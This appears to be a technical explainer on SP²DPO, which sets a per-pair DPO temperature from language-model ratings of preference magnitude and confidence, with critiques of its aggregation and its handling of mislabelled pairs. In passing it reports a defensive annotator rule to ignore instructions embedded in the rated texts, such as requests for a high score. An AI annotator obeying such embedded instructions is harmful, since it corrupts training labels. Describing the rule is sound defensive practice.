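# Labelling Preference Strength with Language Models: Combining Prompts and Annotators to Reduce Variance and Bias

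## What preference strength is and why language models are asked to label it

Preference strength is how much better one answer is than another. It matters in the later stages of training a language model, when developers adjust a model that already writes fluently to make its answers more helpful, accurate and safe. Much of the data for this work consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two answers, with one answer marked as better. People once did all of the marking, but developers now have other language models do much of it, and some also ask those models to rate how much better the preferred answer is.

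Suppose a user asks whether to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. In one pair of answers, the winner warns that the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, while the loser recommends it as a strong cleaner. In another pair, both answers give the correct warning, but the winner is warm and the loser is rather curt. Following the losing answer could put the user in hospital in the first case but would do no harm in the second. An ordinary preference label records only which answer won, so both pairs look equally important in the training data.

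### How training uses a preference pair

Most preference training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, a single number for its quality as a reply to the prompt, and turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability that A is chosen depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, call one preference stronger than another when its reward difference is larger. But nobody observes the rewards, and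 the label records only a single choice, which is compatible with either a small or a large difference.

Older methods first fit a separate reward model to the choices and then train the language model against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do both in one step. Their method, DPO, has this loss for a single pair:

loss = −log σ(β · m)

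m = log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The symbols are as follows:

- x is the prompt, y_w the winner and y_l the loser.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns to answer y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage.
- m is the margin, meaning how far training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's.
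- β is a positive number, the temperature, which the developer sets once for the whole dataset. It has nothing to do with the sampling temperature that controls how varied a model's text is.

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. In the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derive it, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. When training begins, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so m is 0 and the gradient for each pair is proportional to β/2. A larger β therefore makes the initial gradient larger, but it also reduces the margin needed to satisfy the loss. To reach a predicted win probability of 90%, the margin must grow to about 22 when β is 0.1, but only to about 7 when β is 0.3.

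With a single β, the chlorine-gas pair and the tone pair start with the same loss (about 0.69) and the same weight. The weights change during training, shrinking for pairs that the model already orders correctly, but this depends on what the model has learned so far, not directly on how serious the difference is. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *SP²DPO* that using a single β treats all pairs as equally informative. They give each pair its own β, computed from language models' ratings.

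Binary labels still carry some information about strength. If a dataset contains many dangerous errors and the dangerous answer loses every time, the model will learn a large gap between answers of that kind and the alternatives. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard training depends entirely on this kind of generalisation across comparisons to learn strength. They give two reasons to measure it more directly. First, strength labels can imply comparisons that nobody labelled. If A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B must be better than C. Second, strength matters for choices under risk. Whether to take an action that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe depends on how much worse the catastrophe is, and a ranking of the outcomes doesn't include that information. There is also some evidence of a practical benefit.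 In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), models trained on feedback about how much better one response was, rather than only which was better, received better ratings and scored higher on preference benchmarks.

### From graded human comparisons to AI feedback

Graded labels date from the early work on language models. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers had human annotators compare pairs of summaries on a nine-point scale, which measured how confident they were that one summary was better, not how much better it was. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers collected preference strength through their interface, but they dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally.

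Meta used preference grades to train the reward models for *Llama 2* (2023). Human annotators chose the better of two answers and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The reward models were trained to score the chosen answer above the other by a margin that grew with the grade, which helped mainly on pairs whose answers were clearly different. Pairs with lower grades were also harder to judge. On safety data, the safety reward model agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 55.3% of the pairs with the lowest grade, which is not far above chance.

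By then, language models had begun to supply labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the practice to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, brought model-made labels into wide use with DPO. Language models score each answer, and the highest-scoring answer is paired with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. The scores contain information about preference strength, but the standard DPO loss doesn't use it.

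Language models appealed as labellers in large part because they were cheaper than people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of a label at $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. Lambert's 2026 figures show a wider gap, with a human preference costing $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a model's costing less than a cent. But the price depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.0025 per example for a self-hosted model and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the £0.41 that three crowdworkers' labels cost in the same project. Requesting several judgements for every pair multiplies the cost.

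In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data by training three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on equal budgets. They estimated that a human pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic pair, for which models wrote the conversation and chose the winner, costs one to two cents. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every shared budget, from $100 to $1,000. Human data never overtook the best synthetic result on summarisation, and did so on helpfulness only at $13,000 and for only two of the three models.

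This result mostly reflects the quantity of data. A thousand dollars bought 769 human pairs and, at the estimated price, would buy about 98,000 synthetic ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single human label is better than a single synthetic one. The gains from synthetic data also levelled off within the first few hundred dollars. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the data's quality, since every pair came from the same generator and the same judge. Another language model chose the winner between the trained systems, so any bias it shared with the labelling model would have favoured synthetic data.

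### Size, confidence and agreement

The early scales already show a confusion that still runs through the field. "Strength" can mean the size of a difference, the confidence that the difference exists, or the share of people who would agree about it. In the bleach example the three go together, because the gap is large, the chemistry is certain and nearly everyone would choose the same answer. They come apart easily elsewhere:

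- One answer has a spelling mistake and is otherwise identical to the other. The difference is tiny, but it certainly exists, and almost everyone would prefer the clean version.
- Two answers give different doses of an unfamiliar drug. The difference may be enormous, but an annotator unable to check the dose should have little confidence about which answer is better.
- Two answers take opposite sides on a divisive political question. Each reader may have a strong and settled preference while the population splits down the middle.

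On OpenAI's scale, annotators rated their confidence. The lowest grade in *Llama 2* covered both small differences and unsure annotators, so the data cannot separate the two. The Bradley–Terry model also links the size of a difference to agreement, because a given reward difference always implies the same win probability. Converting grades into numbers adds further assumptions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, spaces the grades equally by default, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 2 to 3.

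Size and confidence are loosely related in practice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They again preferred 73.9% of the answers they had first called much better and 58.6% of those they had called slightly better, though the "much better" figure comes from only 46 comparisons.

People also agree less about strength than about direction. The designers in *DesignPref* (2025) picked the same winner 62.4% of the time but gave the same four-way strength label only 38.6% of the time. Some of that drop is expected, because four options leave more room to differ than two. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.248 to 0.114. Human strength labels are therefore an unreliable standard for checking a model's labels.

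The share of people who agree needs a more careful definition. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes each person's probability of choosing a given answer and averages it over the population. If everyone's choice is fixed, this average is the fraction of people who prefer that answer, but it can be the same when individuals waver. For example, the average for A is 70% if 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B, and also if everyone chooses A with a probability of 70%. In both cases, two people picked at random disagree 42% of the time, so one label per person cannot distinguish them. Asking the same person twice can, because people with fixed choices never contradict themselves, whereas those who waver do so 42% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) expresses this as an identity. With choices coded as +1 and −1, the rate of disagreement between different people,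 minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals half the variance in people's average choices.

He and colleagues ask their annotators, the language models that do the labelling, to rate size and confidence separately. However, a model's stated confidence may not match the share of people who would agree.

### Bias, variance and what averaging can remove

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic ones are "low-noise and high-bias". Noise, or variance, is scatter that would change with a different prompt wording, model or run. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and repeating the same measurement does not remove it.

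The "low-noise" description fits language models' choices between answers better than their scores for single answers. When Banerjee and colleagues sampled 32 judgements for each helpfulness pair, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority on average. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models in 50 repeated trials and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores for single answers was noise between runs. A strength label is a score, so it may be less stable than the choice of a winner.

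A simple additive model separates the sources of error:

observed score = true gap + annotator's offset + wording's offset + remaining noise

The annotator's offset is the amount by which a particular model tends to rate gaps too high or too low. The wording's offset is the same thing for a particular version of the instructions, or prompt variant. The remaining noise is whatever differs from one call to the next. Averaging acts on each term differently:

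| Term | Several wordings, one annotator | Several annotators, one wording |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | Stays | Stays |
| Annotator's offset | Stays in full | Shrinks to the annotators' average offset |
| Wording's offset | Shrinks to the wordings' average offset | Stays in full |
| Remaining noise | Shrinks | Shrinks |

Suppose the true preference gap is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three annotators have offsets of +0.25, +0.10 and −0.05, and three prompt wordings have offsets of −0.06, 0 and +0.06. Ignoring noise, the first annotator's average over the three wordings is 0.75, because averaging removes the effect of wording but leaves the annotator's full error. The three annotators average 0.54 with the first wording and 0.60 over all nine combinations. The 0.54 is closer to the true gap only because the first wording's negative offset happens to cancel part of the annotators' positive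 one. The error of 0.10 in the nine-combination average is the annotators' average offset. Adding wordings won't reduce it, and adding annotators will reduce it only if the new ones have a lower average offset.

If J annotators each answer K wordings and their offsets vary independently, the variance of the average is V_a/J + V_w/K + V_e/(JK), where V_a, V_w and V_e are the variances of the annotators' offsets, the wordings' offsets and the noise. An annotator's offset is a bias when that annotator is used alone, but part of it becomes variance when several are drawn. Combining human judgements has a similar benefit. In OpenAI's summarisation data, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

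Studies of judges, the models that evaluate finished systems, suggest that the choice of model usually matters more than the wording of the prompt. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) fitted an additive model to the scores of five judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. With one judge and one answer per question, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a system's overall score, partly because averaging over the 80 questions had reduced the other sources of variance. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy explained 1.2%.

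The same study also shows that the additive model is too simple in assuming that a wording shifts every model's scores by the same amount. Particular combinations of judge and strategy accounted for a further 5.6% of the variance. One model, Gemma 27B, scored well below the other judges when its prompt contained no examples, but close to them under other strategies. Models also differ in how they score particular texts. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes 33.4% of the variance in language-model scores to steady differences between providers, and another 32.2% to a remainder that mixes random noise with differences in how each model scores particular texts.

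These percentages exclude error that all the models share. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's offset from the panel's average, so their model counts a bias common to the whole panel as part of the true score. Detecting such a bias requires an outside reference, such as human ratings. If every annotator overrates every gap by 0.10, all the strength labels rise equally and stay in the same order. But if the annotators all overrate the gap only when the longer answer wins, the order changes, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

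## SP²DPO: nine structured judgements for every preference pair

SP²DPO (Semantic Per-Pair DPO) gives every preference pair its own temperature β before training starts, and training is otherwise ordinary DPO. To set β, He and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen-Max, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash to each rate every pair under three different prompts. A fixed formula then turned the nine judgements into one number. A serious and certain difference should get a β near 0.3, and a trivial or doubtful one a β near 0.03.

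The pairs come from UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback*. The pipeline keeps the existing judgement of which answer is better and adds a model's judgement of how much better it is.

### The three fields of a judgement

Each judgement has three fields:

- **Category** is the kind of difference that matters most in the pair.
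- **Magnitude**, from 0 to 1, is the size of the difference within that category.
- **Confidence**, from 0 to 1, is how sure the annotator is that the difference is real and that the winner deserved to win.

There are six categories in a strict order of priority. If the answers differ in several ways, the annotator must choose the highest category that applies.

| Priority | Category | Typical difference between loser and winner |
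|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Harmful or illegal help, against a refusal or a safer alternative |
| 2 | Factuality | False or invented claims, against correct ones |
| 3 | Instruction | A broken format, length or other explicit constraint, against compliance |
| 4 | Reasoning | Invalid or incoherent argument, against sound argument |
| 5 | Helpfulness | Vague or incomplete help, against clearer and more usable help |
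| 6 | Style | Different tone, length or polish, with much the same content |

He and colleagues justify the order by arguing that mistakes in the higher categories, if reinforced, spread to more of a model's behaviour and are harder to unlearn.

The priority rule can distort the magnitude. Suppose the loser gets a date wrong by one year, while the winner gets it right and is also far more complete. The category has to be Factuality, where the difference is small, so an annotator that follows the instructions literally will give this pair a low magnitude even though the winner is much better overall.

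### Three prompts for the same task

The prompt variants give the annotator different roles and different definitions of the two numbers.

The *conservative* variant describes the annotator as an auditor of the dataset. It caps confidence whenever the preference looks wrong or reasonably debatable. If the annotator can't find an objective reason for preferring the winner, both numbers must be low.

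The *utility-focused* variant defines magnitude as the amount of "learning signal" in the pair. Safety violations, factual errors, failures to follow instructions and invalid reasoning should get high values, while differences of tone, length or phrasing should get low ones. Under a counterfactual check, the magnitude should also be low if a slight improvement to the losing response would probably reverse the preference.

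In the *relative* variant, annotators compare the two answers directly and rate how far apart they are. Values should be low when both answers are reasonable or the difference is mostly stylistic, and high only when the difference is clear and meaningful. He and colleagues included this variant to limit drift in how annotators use the scale.

Some rules apply to all three. The annotator must choose exactly one category and rate magnitude and confidence independently. It must give low confidence to a debatable preference. It must also ignore any instructions inside the texts it is rating, so that a request for a high score within an answer doesn't affect the rating. The reply must consist only of JSON, a machine-readable text format, with no rationale.

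He and colleagues also list a rule that annotators should not reward verbosity and should penalise padding. The conservative and relative prompts state this rule. The utility-focused prompt only lists verbosity among the differences that deserve a low magnitude. This is a weaker safeguard, because the prompt has no warning against mistaking extra length for help when the longer answer wins and also seems slightly more helpful.

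The independence rule also conflicts with other instructions. The conservative prompt requires both magnitude and confidence to be low in the same situation, and the relative prompt recommends low "values" for minor differences without distinguishing between the two. A pair with a tiny but certain difference, such as a single spelling mistake, should have low magnitude and high confidence, but an annotator following the relative prompt could reasonably give it low numbers for both.

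All three variants present the pair in the same template, with the first answer under the heading "Winner Response (preferred in the dataset)" and the second under a matching heading for the loser. An annotator therefore doesn't choose the better answer, and can express disagreement only by lowering its confidence. The labels and the fixed order might also influence the ratings.

He and colleagues publish all nine judgements for six pairs, and these suggest that the prompt wordings don't always measure the same thing. In one pair, the user asks to see an image of a dog, and both answers explain that they can't show one and suggest an image search. Qwen-Max's confidence was 0.40 under the conservative prompt, 0.60 under the relative one and 0.80 under the utility-focused one. GPT-5-mini's was 0.60, 0.72 and 0.90. In another pair, two rewrites of a sentence about a job candidate, GPT-5-mini's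 confidence was 0.25 under the conservative and relative prompts but 0.70 under the utility-focused one.

The prompts' different definitions of confidence probably explain this. The conservative and relative prompts tie confidence to whether the winner is objectively better, while the utility-focused prompt ties it to how reliable the judgement of the gap is. An annotator can be quite sure that a gap is negligible without knowing which answer is better. Gemini-2.0-Flash gave 0.70, 0.60 and 0.70 on both pairs, so the effect isn't universal, and six pairs are too few to estimate its size. But where it occurs, combining the prompts mixes two different quantities as well as reducing noise.

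### Running the annotators

He and colleagues report the same decoding settings for every annotator. The sampling temperature is 0.1, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic. Top-p is 0.8, which limits each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 80% of the probability. The seed is fixed, and each call returns one reply of at most 64 tokens. They chose these settings to get consistent replies in a valid format. They used multiple calls to try different wordings instead of repeating the same question.

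GPT-5-mini can't have run with these settings as listed. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a request to GPT-5-mini raises an error if it includes a temperature or top-p value. An error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives the default of 1 as the only accepted temperature. Since the labels exist, the software presumably left these fields out, so GPT-5-mini's ratings may vary more between runs than a temperature of 0.1 suggests. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* lists medium as the default reasoning effort, but He and colleagues report no reasoning setting alongside their 64-token limit.

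Repeating the annotation exactly may no longer be possible. He and colleagues used dated versions of Qwen-Max and GPT-5-mini, but called Gemini-2.0-Flash by its general, undated name. According to Google's *Gemini deprecations*, a model becomes unavailable after its shutdown date, and a user's post on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, gives Gemini-2.0-Flash's date as 1 June 2026. The final data file has 58 columns and keeps all nine judgements for every pair, so other researchers could still test a different way of combining them without calling any model.

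### Why annotators never choose β

He and colleagues decided against asking annotators for β directly, which would have saved several steps, because it mixes a judgement about two texts with a decision about how to run the training. They expected direct answers to vary more and to encourage "gaming" of the scale. Keeping the ratings separate also lets a developer who wants a different range recalculate every β from the stored ratings, which is useful because a suitable β depends on the model and the training setup.

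The separation isn't complete, however, because the prompts give the annotators a rough idea of what a high rating will do. According to the conservative and utility-focused prompts, a pair influences training more strongly when its gap is both large and reliable, while small or ambiguous differences should have a weak effect according to the relative prompt.

He and colleagues left out written rationales because they considered them a source of verbosity bias and further variation between replies. A separate prompt could collect explanations for auditing without affecting the labels.

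### From nine judgements to one temperature

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each judgement, effective gap = magnitude × confidence.
2. For each annotator, take the median of its effective gaps under the three prompts.
3. For each annotator, β = 0.03 + 0.27 × median gap.
4. For the pair, β = the mean of the three annotators' values.

The median limits the influence of a single prompt that produces an unusual rating, and the mean averages across annotators with different rating tendencies. He and colleagues also define simpler versions that use one annotator, one prompt, or one of each. These follow the same steps with fewer judgements.

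Majority voting decides only the category. If three prompts produce three different categories, the one with the highest priority is used. The category does not enter the formula for β, so the vote has no effect on training. It is used for auditing, for example to check whether safety pairs receive higher temperatures than style pairs. The category can still affect β indirectly, because it determines which difference the annotator measures.

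The following example uses invented effective gaps for one pair:

| Annotator | Conservative | Utility-focused | Relative | Median | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.0462 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1515 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.0948 |

The mean of the last column is 0.0975, which is the pair's β. The plain mean of all nine gaps is 0.344, which would give a β of 0.123. Almost all of the difference comes from annotator A's rating of 0.90, which the median excludes. Excluding it is an improvement if 0.90 is a mistake, but it loses A's only good rating if the relative prompt led A to detect a danger that it had missed under the other prompts.

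Averaging the annotators' gaps first and converting the result to a temperature gives the same answer, because the mapping is a straight line:

mean of (0.03 + 0.27 × gap) = 0.03 + 0.27 × (mean gap)

In the example, the medians average 0.25, and 0.03 + 0.27 × 0.25 is again 0.0975. With a curved mapping, averaging the temperatures and averaging the gaps would give different results. For example, β = 0.03 × 10^gap also ranges from 0.03 to 0.3, but averaging the temperatures would give 0.057 and averaging the gaps 0.053. The formula of He and colleagues also clips each gap to the range from 0 to 1, but this has no effect here because a median of numbers in that range can't fall outside it.

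The order of the earlier steps does matter. Suppose an annotator's three pairs of magnitude and confidence are (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying first gives products of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.25, with a median of 0.18. Taking the medians first gives 0.5 for both magnitude and confidence, and their product is 0.25.

### What a larger β does to a pair

He and colleagues chose the range from 0.03 to 0.3 to surround 0.1, a common default in training software. A pair reaches 0.1 when its effective gap is about 0.26, so a fairly modest rating is enough to raise its temperature above that default.

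They describe a high β as strong enforcement of a preference and a low β as weak enforcement. That is accurate at the start of training, but less so later. The pull of a pair on the model is proportional to

β × σ(−β × m)

where m is again the margin in the DPO loss. At a margin of 0, the pull is 0.15 for a pair with a β of 0.3 and 0.015 for a pair with a β of 0.03, a ratio of ten to one. As the margin grows, the high-β pair's pull fades much faster. The two are equal at a margin of about 10.4, and beyond that the supposedly weak pair pulls harder. To reach a predicted win probability of 90%, it also needs a margin of about 73, ten times as large as the high-β pair's.

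For this reason, a per-pair β differs from multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed weight. He and colleagues prove that no fixed weights can reproduce its effect, because the weight needed to match a given β changes with the margin. They consider it an advantage that high-β pairs fade quickly, since this concentrates training on pairs the model has not yet learned to separate. How often training reaches margins large enough to reverse the order depends on the model and how long it is trained.

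### Six published pairs

The examples from He and colleagues show what the pipeline produces on real data. The annotator columns give each model's median effective gap.

| Pair | Category | Qwen-Max | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find a turkey vulture to ride | Safety | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.257 |
| Whether more acid brings pH closer to zero | Factuality | 1.000 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.294 |
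| Classifying an Indian dish | Instruction | 1.000 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 0.287 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Reasoning | 0.720 | 0.630 | 0.420 | 0.189 |
| Showing an image of a dog | Helpfulness | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| Rewriting a sentence about a candidate | Style | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.067 |

The Indian dish row corrects an error by He and colleagues. GPT-5-mini's three gaps for that pair were 0.855, 0.810 and 0.9025. The paper lists the largest as the median and gives a β of 0.291. The actual median is 0.855, which gives a β of 0.287 under the paper's own rule. The difference is too small to matter for training.

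Most of the ordering is sensible. The pH question has one right answer, and the losing response gets it backwards. That pair receives almost the highest possible β. The two replies about the dog are nearly interchangeable, and their pair receives one of the lowest values.

The reasoning pair is less reassuring. The user asks whether "award_winner is beginning organization" implies "award_winner is starting organization". The correct answer is yes, because the two verbs mean the same thing here, but both responses are no. The preferred response invents a different second sentence, that the award winner is a journalist, and argues about that. The rejected response at least discusses the right words, although it wrongly treats "beginning" and "starting" as different. It is hard to see an objective reason for this preference, and both numbers should be low under the conservative prompt's rules.

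Yet all nine confidence ratings for this pair lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and the resulting β is almost twice the common default. None of the ratings indicates serious doubt, so aggregating them could not reveal the problem. Varying the prompt also added little. Qwen-Max's effective gap was 0.72 under all three prompts and Gemini-2.0-Flash's was 0.42, so for those two models three calls gave the same result as one. The example shows that judgements can agree across prompts and models even when the label is bad. But it is a single example, which He and colleagues chose to illustrate a medium temperature, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

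### Disagreement measures and untested corrections

The nine judgements can also be used to measure disagreement between prompts and between annotators. For prompts, He and colleagues propose the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of an annotator's three gaps from their median. For annotators, they propose either the standard deviation or the median absolute deviation of the three β values. In the invented example above, the standard deviation is about 0.043.

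The measure for prompts works poorly with only three of them. The median is itself one of the gaps, so one of the three distances is always 0 and the result is always the smaller of the other two. A single outlier can never affect it. In the example, annotator A's gaps of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90 give a disagreement of 0.01, while annotator B's gaps of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45 give 0.05. B therefore scores as more sensitive to wording, although A's gaps span 0.85 and B's only 0.10. The range would be a better warning sign for three prompts.

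This flaw would also affect the optional damping that He and colleagues suggest. Damping multiplies an annotator's gap by a factor that falls as its disagreement between prompts rises, for example exp(−λ × disagreement), where the constant λ sets the strength of the damping. With λ equal to 5, A's gap would shrink by 5% and B's by 22%, even though B is the more consistent annotator. Damping also only lowers β, and lowering the pair's influence is the wrong response if some prompts reveal a real danger and others don't.

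He and colleagues list several other ways of combining the judgements, none of which they tested:

- Weighted means would give more influence to prompts or annotators that had proved reliable, for instance on a small set of pairs checked by people.
- A median over annotators, or a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values, would limit the effect of one extreme annotator. With three annotators, a mean trimmed by one value at each end is the same as the median. In the example, either would lower β from 0.0975 to 0.0948.
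- A Huber estimate would treat values near the centre like a mean and reduce the influence of distant ones.
- Pooling would average all nine gaps at once, with or without weights, instead of taking medians first.

The most ambitious proposal is to fit a model to the whole dataset that treats each rating as the sum of a true gap, annotator and prompt offsets, and noise, and then to subtract the estimated offsets. This is a natural idea if, for example, Gemini-2.0-Flash rates every pair lower than the other annotators do.

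But the correction would achieve very little on this dataset. The same three annotators rated every retained pair under the same three prompts, so the same offsets enter every pair's average. If the offsets must average zero across annotators and across prompts, the least-squares estimate of a pair's gap is the plain mean of its nine ratings. The estimate in the worked example would again be 0.344, and A's outlier would regain its influence. Offset correction is useful when different annotators rate different pairs, because then a pair's average depends on which annotators rated it. It can't detect an offset that all the annotators share. Human audits could reveal one, and He and colleagues suggest them as a future safeguard, but their pipeline doesn't include any.

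### Calls and cost

The source data contained 61,135 pairs. He and colleagues removed 11 duplicates and 101 records with an empty prompt or answer, which left 61,023. They then excluded another 1,063 pairs that lacked a complete set of valid judgements because of timeouts, malformed replies or the providers' content filters. The filters are more likely to block pairs with unsafe text, so the highest-priority category may have lost a disproportionate share of its pairs.

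Nine judgements for each of the 59,960 remaining pairs make 539,640 successful calls. If every call was also tried once for the pairs that were later excluded, the total would be 549,207 before retries.

In the cost formula from He and colleagues, the cost of a call is the average number of input tokens times the model's price per input token, plus the same product for output tokens. The formula sums this cost over all nine combinations of annotator and prompt, then multiplies the sum by the number of pairs and by a factor that allows for repeated calls after failures. They give no total in dollars.

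Labelling with small models appears affordable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* lists GPT-5-mini at $0.25 per million input tokens. If each call used 1,000 input tokens, the input for that model's 179,880 successful calls would cost about $45. Output is charged separately. A developer pays for the labels once and can reuse them for any model trained on the same pairs.

### What multiplying magnitude by confidence loses

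He and colleagues ask for magnitude and confidence separately to avoid merging size and reliability into one score, but their formula multiplies the two together before training. A magnitude of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.2 gives the same effective gap, 0.18, as a magnitude of 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9. The earlier examples of the unfamiliar drug doses and the spelling mistake could therefore both get a β of 0.0786.

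The pair about doses should go to an expert, because the answer matters and the label may be wrong. The pair about the spelling mistake needs no further checking and should have little influence on training. The separate ratings remain in the data file, so a developer could use them to find the doubtful, high-stakes pairs, but the training process treats both kinds of pair the same way.

The product has a sensible interpretation if confidence is the probability that the gap exists and the only alternative is no gap at all. It is then the expected size of the gap. But the prompts also ask annotators to lower their confidence if the label may be the wrong way round, and in that case the alternative is a gap in the opposite direction. If confidence is the probability that the winner is really better, and the gap would be equally large either way, the expected gap is

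magnitude × confidence − magnitude × (1 − confidence) = magnitude × (2 × confidence − 1)

This equals 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and is negative below that. In SP²DPO's formula, by contrast, a magnitude of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5 give an effective gap of 0.45 and a β of 0.1515, which is higher than the common default. Even if an annotator had no idea which of two doses was safe, the pair would initially push the model towards the listed winner more strongly than usual. The conservative prompt's ceiling on confidence is meant to prevent this, but it applies to only one of the three prompts, and the median can override it.

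### Mislabelled pairs still train in the wrong direction

Annotators can't swap the answers or remove a pair, even when they recognise that its label is wrong. If all three give a confidence of 0, the effective gap is 0 and β takes its lowest value, 0.03. Because β is still positive, the loss still rewards the model for making the listed winner more likely relative to the loser. The initial pull is a tenth as strong as at the highest β, but it is in the wrong direction.

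He and colleagues keep β above 0 partly so that the reference model keeps restraining training. That makes sense when the whole dataset shares one β. But if β is 0 for a single pair, that pair's loss is constant and has no effect on training. This is equivalent to deleting the pair, which is a reasonable way to handle a label that every annotator rejects.

The same applies to pairs without a real difference. *S-SPPO* (2026), a self-play training method, forces a tie when two answers have the same meaning, because its judge would otherwise confidently pick an arbitrary winner. SP²DPO would still weakly favour one answer.

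How much this matters depends on the number of bad labels. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with independent reward models. Two general-purpose models scored the listed winner higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. Reward models make mistakes too, so not every mismatch is a bad label, but a rate of about one in four suggests that doubtful labels are common.

Reducing the influence of mislabelled pairs would still help. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the annotators caught every one, and the correct pairs had an average β of 0.15, the wrong pairs would supply about 6% of the total initial pull, compared with 25% under a single β. So the floor does limited damage as long as the annotators recognise the errors.

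Safety is a harder case. In the same experiment, a scorer trained on safety data agreed with the listed winner only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. *Helpful or Safe?* takes this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness when it conflicts with safety. SP²DPO instead ranks Safety first and Helpfulness fifth. When the more helpful answer won and the safer one lost, an annotator that follows this order should reject the label, but it can reduce β no lower than 0.03. If it defers to the word "Winner" in the prompt, it may report a large safety gap with high confidence, and the pair will train the model towards the less safe answer at nearly full strength.

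## What training on the SP²DPO labels achieved

He and colleagues trained four small language models to test the per-pair temperatures. On three of them, they ran the full ensemble of three annotators and three prompts, which scored higher than random temperatures and slightly lower than ordinary DPO with a tuned β each time. A larger β gives a pair more influence early in training but also limits how far the pair needs to move the model, which helps in interpreting these small differences.

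### How β changes what a pair teaches

The formula given earlier for a pair's pull, β · σ(−βm), comes from differentiating the DPO loss −log σ(βm), where m is the margin. The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), so the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−βm) · gradient of m

The gradient of m is the direction that widens the margin, and β · σ(−βm) determines how strongly the pair moves the model in that direction. The factor σ(−βm) is the probability that the model in training, read as a predictor of preferences, assigns to the wrong answer winning. Raising β increases the factor β itself, but once the margin is positive, it also shrinks σ(−βm).

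| Margin m | Pull at β = 0.3 | Pull at β = 0.1 | Pull at β = 0.03 | Weight that turns the β = 0.1 pull into the β = 0.3 pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.286 | 0.0731 | 0.0172 | 3.91 |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.0500 | 0.0150 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.0547 | 0.0378 | 0.0139 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.0142 | 0.0269 | 0.0128 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.0033 | 0.0182 | 0.0117 | 0.18 |

At a margin of 10, the smallest and largest β in the SP²DPO range give a pair almost equal influence, and the common default of 0.1 gives it about twice as much as either. For any positive margin m, a pair's influence is greatest when β is about 1.28/m, so above a margin of roughly 4.3, raising β beyond 0.3 would weaken that influence.

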